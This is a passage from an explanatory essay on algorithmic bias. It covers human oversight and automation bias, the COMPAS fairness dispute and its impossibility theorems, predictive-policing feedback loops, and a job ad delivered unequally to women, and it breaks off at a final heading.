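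So far the reviewers have followed the software equally often whichever group it favored. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's stereotypes and discounting it when it doesn't. Suppose reviewers follow the software 90% of the time when it recommends someone from group A but only 50% of the time when it recommends someone from group B, and otherwise choose evenly. Applicants from group A then win 95% of the pairs in which the software recommends them and 25% of the others. Even if the software is perfectly balanced, the result is not:

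0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60

When the software recommends group A in 80% of pairs, group A's share rises to 81%. The reviewers now make the bias slightly worse, and an audit of the software alone would not reveal this.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tried to separate these two biases in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some of them that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led people to follow the algorithm more than the expert, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

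The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. These findings are evidence of selective adherence but not of automation bias.

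Only the third experiment used civil servants, 1,345 of them, and it found neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they had no similar group from before the scandal.

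Their results are compatible with the Washington experiment because they define automation bias more narrowly, as giving more weight to a machine than to an equally good human adviser. Wilson and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their participants might have copied a biased colleague just as readily. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites another study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. Whether a recruiter trusts software too much or would trust any adviser makes little difference to a rejected applicant.

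The Washington participants also showed little selective adherence. For high-paid jobs, they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time, whichever group the bias favored. American judges may be more selective. Green cites research in which judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. These decisions widened racial gaps in detention after courts introduced the scores. In such cases, the final decision can be biased even if the score is not.

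### The case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. His main argument is that all 41 assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when they mostly can't.

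An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. Discretion helps only if people know when to disagree, and most of the research Green reviews finds that they don't. London police officers thought matches from a live face recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Rules on meaningful oversight often call for explanations of the algorithm's advice, but explanations can make people trust the advice even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

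Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to spot the algorithms' mistakes. This is part of why oversight is difficult, since spotting a mistake can be harder than making the prediction.

Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed tools seem safe and shift the blame to the people who use them. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the city's police chief and the companies behind the face recognition system blamed the investigators. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they had decided to deploy the system. He would require an agency to justify any such algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

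Schwartz and colleagues similarly write that relying on professionals to keep automated systems in check "is not a viable approach", and that experts may use a system's apparent objectivity as cover for their own biases. But they blame the failures partly on a lack of "procedural and cultural support", which suggests that oversight could work better with it. The Washington researchers also conclude, in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, that current rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. But they want to keep people involved in hiring decisions, because people can be flexible and take responsibility in ways that software can't.

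### When reviewers catch errors

Some reviewers do catch an algorithm's mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A technical fault made it show wrong scores for some families, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, which could contradict a wrong score. The Washington participants had no comparable evidence against a recommendation because the candidates were equally good, and a single choice between equally good candidates can't reveal a bias. I think this difference explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

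The evidence from courts is also less one-sided than Green suggests. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites an experiment in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. It also reports that a subset of judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations. An average across all judges can hide those who are good at knowing when to disagree, though a court would still need a way to identify them.

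Snow interviewed frontline officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined an algorithm's output with their own judgment, some ignored the output, and few simply deferred to it. The interviews are useful evidence of how officials understand their work, but weaker evidence of how the algorithm affects them, because people in the Washington experiment who thought little of the advice still followed it.

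Green reports that people make better use of an algorithm's advice if they have to reach a preliminary decision before seeing it. The recruiter then starts from her own assessment, although she may still anchor on it.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried warning people about possible bias as they made decisions. They asked 48 people without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners. The researchers gave identical criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so differences in treatment could not come from the records. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias.

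With the charts, participants showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone, but the charts had no significant effect on automation bias. The recommendations were balanced by design, so following them would in itself have made people's decisions fairer. A better comparison is with the same advice without charts, and the improvement over that was only marginal. The charts also showed randomly generated numbers rather than measurements of a real model. The experiment therefore gives some reason to try such warnings, but it does not show that they would protect applicants from a system that actually favors one group.

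Even a careful reviewer needs working conditions that allow her to question the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases the system is known to get wrong and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers. If the call center judges recruiters by how many applications they process each day, a recruiter who stops to question a score gets a worse performance review.

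*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into several layers. In one example, a system transcribes and evaluates job interviews but makes more transcription errors for some applicants. The person handling an interview can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Staff who oversee the system as a whole can switch off the evaluation, and compliance staff can also propose ways to fix the fairness problem. Layered oversight seems better suited to the bias in the Washington experiment, because someone who can see many decisions can notice a pattern that no single recruiter could.

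### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers separate duties for different sources of bias in high-risk systems, which include software for recruiting and evaluating job candidates (*BiasLab*, 2026). Article 10 requires developers to use relevant and sufficiently representative training data and to check it for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 14 requires them to design systems so that human overseers can disregard the output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 15 addresses feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after its release uses its own biased outputs as input. These duties were originally due to apply to hiring systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027, at the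 latest.

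## A criminal risk score judged fair and unfair by different error measures

American judges often see a risk score before deciding whether a defendant can await trial at home. One of the best-known scores comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program made by Northpointe, now operating as equivant. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe replied that it was fair. Their figures barely conflicted because they measured different kinds of error.

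### Scores and new arrests in Broward County

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Defendants answer its 137 questions themselves, or staff fill in the answers from criminal records. ProPublica reported that Northpointe would not disclose its calculations, though the company said education and employment were among the factors. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 answers concern a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score.

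For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, since the county mainly uses COMPAS for decisions about pretrial release, and looked up their later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. To count errors, they treated a medium or high score as a flag. The table covers the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people whose records they considered long enough.

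| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS had similar overall accuracy for both groups, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. But among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who did have a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. Counting only high scores as flags lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between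 them.

Some of this difference reflects age and criminal history. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that flagged defendants had roughly the same chance of a new arrest whether they were Black or white, a property called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica found that defendants with the same score also had about the same chance of a new arrest in both groups, so COMPAS was also calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed both findings, at least approximately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that both sides were right.

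Both sides counted the same people but divided by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest, or 37% of all flagged Black defendants and 45% of all Black defendants with no new arrest. It also flagged 349 white defendants who had no new arrest, or 41% of all flagged white defendants and 23% of all white defendants with no new arrest. COMPAS therefore looks slightly harsher on white defendants by the first measure and much harsher on Black defendants by the second.

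A judge reading a score needs the first percentage because she wants to know how likely the person is to be arrested again. A defendant who would not be arrested again has more reason to care about the second, the chance that the score will count against him anyway.

Predictive parity was not exact either. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reanalyzed the COMPAS data with the same cutoff and found a statistically significant difference between Black and white defendants in the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. In ProPublica's counts, the gap is 4 percentage points and falls just short of significance in a simple test, so it matters little to the dispute.

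Such a gap can arise even when the scores are calibrated. Suppose a score of 5 means a 50% chance of a new arrest and a score of 9 means a 70% chance, in both groups. If the flagged people in group A are split evenly between the two scores, 60% of them will have a new arrest. If 80% of the flagged people in group B score 5 and the rest score 9, 54% of them will. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy predictive parity. If the scores are only roughly calibrated, the method leaves a gap of at most twice the largest calibration error.

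### Why the error rates could not match

Chouldechova showed that an instrument with predictive parity must have unequal error rates whenever the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who are arrested again. Predictive parity means that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are arrested again, is the same for each group. The error rates are the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

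The people whom the instrument flags correctly make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and those it flags wrongly make up (1 − p) × FPR. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. It follows that:

(1 − p) × FPR = (1 − PPV)/PPV × p × (1 − FNR)

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same for two groups but the base rate is not, the false positive rate has to differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. In group A, where the base rate is 0.5, 500 people will have a new arrest and the instrument flags 300 of them. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone flagged, so the instrument also flags 200 of the 500 people who will have no new arrest, a false positive rate of 0.40. In group B, where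 the base rate is 0.3, it flags 180 of the 300 people who will have a new arrest and 120 of the 700 who won't, a false positive rate of 0.17.

This happens because even a score that is correct about everyone's risk produces false positives. Of ten people who each have a 60% chance of being arrested again, about four will not be, and all four are false positives if the instrument flagged them. A group with more people above the cutoff has more of these cases and fewer low-risk people to bring down its false positive rate.

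In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Because these rates differed, some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable under predictive parity, which means that flagged defendants in both groups are equally likely to have a new arrest. The equation doesn't determine how that imbalance is split between false positives and false negatives. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept predictive parity but lowered its false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, compared with the 28% it actually missed.

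The other option is to equalize both error rates and give up predictive parity, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. Across the whole Broward County sample, the false positive rate was about 32% and the false negative rate about 37%. With those rates in both groups, 67% of flagged Black defendants and 56% of flagged white defendants would have been arrested again. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag more seriously when the defendant was Black.

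Unequal error rates matter most when a flag brings a harsher penalty. Suppose flagged defendants got sentences a year longer than everyone else's. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants, which is 12 months times the difference in false positive rates. Chouldechova ran a similar exercise with sentence ranges based on Pennsylvania's guidelines. In that exercise, Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same outcome at every offense level except the most serious, which had too few cases to tell.

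### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result that needs no cutoff. They considered scores that are probabilities and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to have the predicted trait, and likewise for every other score.
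- Balance for the negative class: people without the trait have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the trait have the same average score in both groups.

No method of scoring can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people without the trait and y the average score of people with it, and suppose both are the same in the two groups, as the balance conditions require. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

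p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). For given values of x and y, only one value of p satisfies this equation, unless x is 0 and y is 1. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, with everyone without the trait scoring 0 and everyone with it scoring 1.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee that a given score meets them. The simplest score that does gives everyone the same number, so it can't distinguish people by risk. The theorem also applies to people who estimate risk without software, so a judge whose estimates were calibrated would face the same conflict.

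### How much the conflict matters in practice

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the result, in which a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The size of the conflict depends on the gap in base rates, so compromise is possible when the gap is small. With base rates of 0.40 and 0.38 in the earlier example, the false positive rates would be 0.27 and 0.25, a difference few people would contest.

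*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes that the theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs. It cites an experiment on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities instead of requiring none, and found many models that were approximately fair by several measures thought to be incompatible. That is a good reason to look for such models before giving up on one of the measures. The finding is less encouraging for Broward County, where equal error rates would have left a gap of about 11 percentage points between groups in the share of flagged defendants who reoffended.

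*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the earlier theoretical limits from particular combinations of fairness criteria to any finite list of them. It also shows that, when base rates differ, if developers remove every trace of group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, the remaining data is of no use for predicting the outcome.

Because of these conflicts, a developer can often find one measure by which a system looks fair. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off, and reports several side by side. It also describes how researchers tried to use the exception for equal base rates by resampling hiring data until the groups' base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity. When the researchers used data from audit studies, in which employers typically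 receive matched applications from fictitious candidates, a disparity of about 10% remained.

### Where the base rates come from

Both theorems take the base rates as given, and the Broward County base rates have two problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified the smaller one, a mistake in ProPublica's files. The reporters dropped people with no new arrest whom they could not follow for two years, but did not apply the same cutoff to people with a new arrest. This overstates the base rates and the share of flagged people with a new arrest. It should affect the false positive and false negative rates much less, since each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

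The larger problem is that an arrest is a proxy for an offense. Chouldechova notes that police had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest FBI figures at the time. Some people in the table with no new arrest had probably committed another crime without getting caught.

Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 30%, and a score calibrated to arrests will rate group A as riskier. If the difference comes from where the police patrol or whom they stop, the score carries systemic bias that no accuracy test using those records can detect. With records of actual offenses, the base rates would be equal and the theorem's second exception would apply.

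The evidence that this happens is strongest for drug crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite figures showing that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Black and white Americans are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, yet the police arrest Black people for possessing it at about twice the rate. (Arrests for selling drugs are part of the first comparison, so it isn't exact.)

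For violent crime, though, much of the evidence suggests that racial gaps in arrests reflect differences in offending more than biased policing. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a Bureau of Justice Statistics report, found that Black people made up 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes and 13% of the population. That gap alone doesn't show how much is due to policing and how much to offending. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the racial makeup of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the makeup in arrest records.

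They also examined about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. For murder and rape, Black and white offenders were about equally likely to be arrested. For robbery and assault, arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places with a larger share of Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that Black residents with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. If so, unequal policing causes arrest records to understate some violent offending by Black people.

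These results cover only crimes that the police knew about, and the estimated effect of race changed direction depending on which incidents went into the model. In a study by the criminologists Lantz and Wenger, arrest was less likely across all incidents when the offender was Black. But when they looked only at Black and white people who had committed a crime together, the Black offender was more likely to be arrested. Fogliato and colleagues describe that difference as slight, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, apparently citing the same study, say that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offense.

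COMPAS's general recidivism score covers any new misdemeanor or felony. For some of these offenses, arrests probably exaggerate the racial gap in offending, and for others they may understate it. The Broward records can't establish how much of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A gap remains when only violent crime is counted. In ProPublica's analysis of the separate violence score, 14% of Black defendants and 9% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime, and the false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Any part of the gap that reflects real differences in offending may still have systemic causes, such as poverty created by past discrimination.

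### What a fairness measure takes for granted

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) developed a framework for this kind of disagreement. They distinguish three "spaces", each a set of people or outcomes with a measure of how similar any two are. The construct space contains the qualities that people would ideally base a decision on, such as someone's propensity to commit crime. The observed space contains what they can record, such as a family history of crime, and the decision space contains the possible results. They define a procedure as fair if people close together in the construct space get similar decisions.

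Nobody can observe the construct space, so guaranteeing fairness requires an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two. Under "what you see is what you get", the records reproduce people's true similarities with little distortion, so treating people with similar records alike is fair. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, and any large difference in the records comes from how they were collected. Giving the groups similar results then avoids discrimination.

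In the example with recorded base rates of 40% and 30%, someone who accepts the first assumption will treat the gap as a real difference in risk and flag more people from group A. Someone who accepts the second will treat it as a fault in the data and flag both groups equally. But trusting distorted records passes the distortion on, and equalizing results between groups that really differ is unfair to the group that does better on the task. The second assumption can also be a moral position, held by people who may accept that the groups differ now but think the difference is outside individuals' control and should not count against them.

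Even with accurate records, a yes-or-no decision is not perfectly fair in this sense, because two people with almost the same risk can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, wherever the county sets it.

The original framework does not separately represent the gap between an outcome and its recorded substitute. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) presents a four-space version that does, using creditworthiness and loan default as an example. For COMPAS, the outcome is reoffending and the recorded substitute is a new arrest.

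ProPublica's measure, equal error rates, and Northpointe's, predictive parity, both count a new arrest as reoffending, so both assume that arrest records are about equally reliable for each group. Comparing the shares of defendants COMPAS flagged, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, does not require that assumption. But requiring equal shares makes sense only if one thinks the groups are equally risky or should be treated as if they were, and Chouldechova finds that requirement hard to justify for recidivism.

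Mathematical corrections have the same limitation. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) proposes a method for trading off incompatible fairness criteria, but acknowledges that the method works only on observed data. It can repair distorted scores if the recorded outcomes are close to the truth, but not if they are wrong.

### Accuracy against a doubtful record

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply this reasoning to the common objection that fairness reduces accuracy. They first compared Black defendants with other defendants who had similar recorded characteristics, including criminal history, and estimated that being Black raised a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%. They call this a causal effect of race, but their methods can balance only recorded characteristics, so unrecorded differences may explain some of the increase.

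Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained their own model to predict COMPAS's ratings. In the original data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a score of 6 or more, and in the new model's predictions they were 2.66 times as likely. The researchers conclude that common AI models amplify the bias in their training data. Because their model learned from COMPAS's ratings, the result shows what can happen when one model imitates another, but it is little evidence of whether COMPAS itself exaggerated a bias in arrest records.

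When they forced the model to rate similar shares of each group as high-risk, its accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. They argue that this does not necessarily make the public less safe, because safety depends on whether someone will commit a violent crime, which the model's accuracy does not measure. The argument holds in the example where both groups reoffend equally often, because a model that rated the groups as equally risky would predict arrests less accurately but offenses more accurately.

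It is much harder to know whether the same is true in Broward County, since no dataset records who actually reoffended. Fogliato and colleagues' findings also complicate the claim that such constraints could improve predictions of violence. If arrests understate robbery and assault by Black offenders, bringing the two groups' ratings closer together could make them less accurate.

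## Bias that builds up while a system is in use

Arrest records depend partly on where the police look, and some departments use predictive software to decide where to look. The crimes they find there become data for the next prediction, which creates a feedback loop. Testing the software before release can miss the resulting bias because the loop has not started yet.

Feedback loops can arise outside policing and without prejudice. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, and from 2011 to 2014 it consistently predicted too many cases. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) recount a common explanation that Google had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. A loop can also form when some people use a system less than others. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of non-native English speakers, who use voice assistants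 less and so leave less data for the next version.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used predictive software to look for drug crime. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a simulated population of the city with answers from a 2011 national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city and across racial groups. But two areas with mostly nonwhite, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

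They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of such software, on the police records. It borrows its mathematics from the study of earthquakes and treats each crime as a shock that makes more crimes nearby likely for a while. For each small area of the city it calculates:

predicted rate = μ + Σ θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum covers the crimes already on record there. θ sets how much each crime adds, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1, a crime from yesterday adds 0.045 to the number expected today, and one from 30 days ago adds about 0.0025. The formula does not use race or income, but it includes only crimes that the police recorded.

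Lum and Isaac counted how often the algorithm would have flagged each area for extra policing during 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. This disparity came from the imbalance in the old records, not from a feedback loop.

A second run of the simulated year added a feedback loop by increasing observed crimes by 20% wherever the software sent police. These extra crimes were included in the data used for the following days' predictions. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city grew much larger than in the first run. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not how large it would be in a real city.

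The estimate of drug use has a weakness too, because it assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum notes in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The Markup (2021) also points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police department.

PredPol replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to the choice of example, but in making it PredPol also concedes the main point, that records of crimes the police discover themselves are a poor guide to where crime happens.

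According to The Markup, the company's founders later studied data from Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of color were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software did not make matters worse, at least at first. But human analysts often work from the same records, so the comparison can't rule out a feedback loop in either method.

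All three categories of bias can contribute. The department's past patrols put a systemic bias into the records, and treating those records as a representative sample of crime is a statistical bias. Human bias enters if officers look harder for offenses in a place because the software predicted them there.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically with an urn. Suppose a town has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. The urn holds 60 red balls for the crimes on record in A and 40 black balls for those in B. Each day the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same color.

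Suppose also that the districts have equal crime, so that a visit to either one has a 10% chance of finding some. When the police next add a ball, it will be red with probability 0.6, which makes the count 61 of 101, and black with probability 0.4, which leaves it at 60 of 101. A's expected share is then:

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.60

The same calculation applies after every later ball, so A's expected share of the patrols stays at 60%. The new records seem to confirm the old ones, and no one can learn from the counts that the two districts are equal.

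In any single run, the share drifts and then settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The shape of that distribution depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40, the final share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so it usually ends up between 50% and 70%. With 6 and 4, the average is still 60%, but B ends up with most of the patrols in about one run in four. The crime rates do not affect the outcome, which depends on old records and chance early in the run.

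The police could discover the truth if they also recorded where the officer went. After 1,000 days they would have found about 60 new crimes in 600 visits to A and 40 in 400 visits to B, or one crime per ten visits in each.

Now suppose the rates differ slightly, at 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, so B should get 52% of them. If the urn starts out evenly split, the probability that the next recorded crime is in B is 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), which is also 52%. But once B's share reaches 52%, the officer visits B more often, and the probability rises to about 55%. B's share therefore tends to grow past the correct value. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run B gets all the patrols, even though A has nearly as much crime.

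However, the long run can be very long. In this urn, if each record is measured relative to its starting size, B's record grows roughly as A's record raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two crime rates. If each district starts with 50 crimes on record, B's record would have to reach about a trillion crimes, which no town will ever see, before B got 90% of the patrols. The danger is more realistic when the crime rates are further apart, or when the software discards old records so that each new one counts for more.

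Both were true in the simulations. The researchers took two areas of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first area should have received 57% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved toward 100%.

Residents also report crimes, and those reports don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues show that reports weaken the loop without eliminating it. In their formula, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, the first Oakland area ends up with about 60% of the patrols, only 3 percentage points more than it should. But this assumes that people in both areas report crime at its true rate. If residents of one area distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports add another bias.

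### Correcting the records

To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some of the crimes that officers discover out of the data. The more often the police visit a district, the more of the crimes discovered there they should leave out. In the urn model, this means drawing a second ball after finding a crime and adding a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in color.

Suppose the police make 900 visits to district A and 100 to district B, and in both districts they find a crime on one visit in ten. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. They then drop 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 for each district. The data now correctly show the same level of crime in both.

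This throws away 82 of 100 records. An older method from survey statistics keeps them all by dividing each count by its share of visits, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B.

A police department can apply the correction without access to the software's code, because it only filters the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested this with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years. The division of patrols between two areas varied widely from run to run without the correction. Applying it kept the results around the right value, though they were still noisy.

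The correction accounts for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. If they stop more people per visit in A and find 12 crimes per 100 visits instead of 10, the corrected data will show 20% more crime in A even if the true rates are equal. The researchers acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries don't track true crime rates.

### A job ad that reached more men

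Bias can also appear as soon as a system goes into use, without any feedback loop. Schwartz and colleagues describe a careers ad that reached over 20% more men than women. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) report placing the ad on Facebook for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math. It read "Information about STEM careers", and they ran it in 191 countries, each time with instructions to show it to men and women aged 18 or over.

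The table combines all countries. The second column shows how many times men saw the ad for every 100 times women saw it.

| Age | Men's views per 100 women's views | Men who clicked, per 10,000 views | Women who clicked, per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 115 | 15 | 18 |
| 25–34 | 134 | 13 | 15 |
| 35–44 | 145 | 12 | 17 |
| 45–54 | 137 | 13 | 18 |
| 55–64 | 119 | 15 | 21 |
| 65+ | 125 | 16 | 21 |

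Women were more likely than men to click on the ad at every age, so a lack of interest doesn't explain why the software showed it to fewer of them. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men, so there was no shortage of women to show it to. To test whether the gap reflected prejudice in the countries where the software operated, Lambrecht and Tucker compared it with World Bank figures on women's employment, schooling and legal equality, and found no relationship.

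Their preferred explanation is the price of attention. When someone opens a page, Facebook holds an instant auction among advertisers. The website initially offered at most 20 cents a click in every country, for men and women alike. Suppose the best rival offer is 15 cents for a man's click and 25 cents for a woman's. The careers ad wins the first auction and loses the second, although nobody involved wanted to exclude women. (Facebook also favors ads that a user is likely to click, which should have helped this one with women.)

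Facebook's suggested bids support this explanation. They were about 5 cents higher for women on average, and 10 to 13 cents higher for women aged 25 to 44, an age range in which men's lead in views was also large. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to go on to buy something, so such retailers have good reason to outbid a careers website.

An analyst reading the code would probably have found only the aim of keeping costs down, and the campaign's own data would have been more misleading. Fewer women saw the ad, but the average price per click was almost identical, at 12.1 cents for both sexes, so an analyst might have concluded that price had nothing to do with the difference. However, the website paid only for auctions it won, and it probably lost the ones in which showing the ad to women was expensive. The cause was other companies' bids, which neither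 the website nor the researchers could see. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore call their evidence on the auction suggestive rather than conclusive.

The pattern recurred in smaller American tests on Google's ad network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, women accounted for only about 14% of views. It was also the only platform where men were more likely to click, so the software may have learned to show men the ad more often, adding to the effect of the price difference.

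The website could have bought separate ads for women, but when the researchers tried this, Facebook rejected the ad because it does not allow employment ads that exclude one sex. That rule is meant to comply with federal discrimination law. The researchers suggest that platforms could instead let advertisers choose to distribute an ad equally.

Schwartz and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the women the ad was meant for "never saw" it, since women saw it almost 2 million times. Their categories describe the case reasonably well. Norms about who does the shopping are systemic, and a computational step that minimized cost turned them into unequal ad delivery. But the skew doesn't fit their narrow definition of "emergent bias", even though it appears only in use, because the system was doing what its makers had built it to do.

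### People who learned a model's bias

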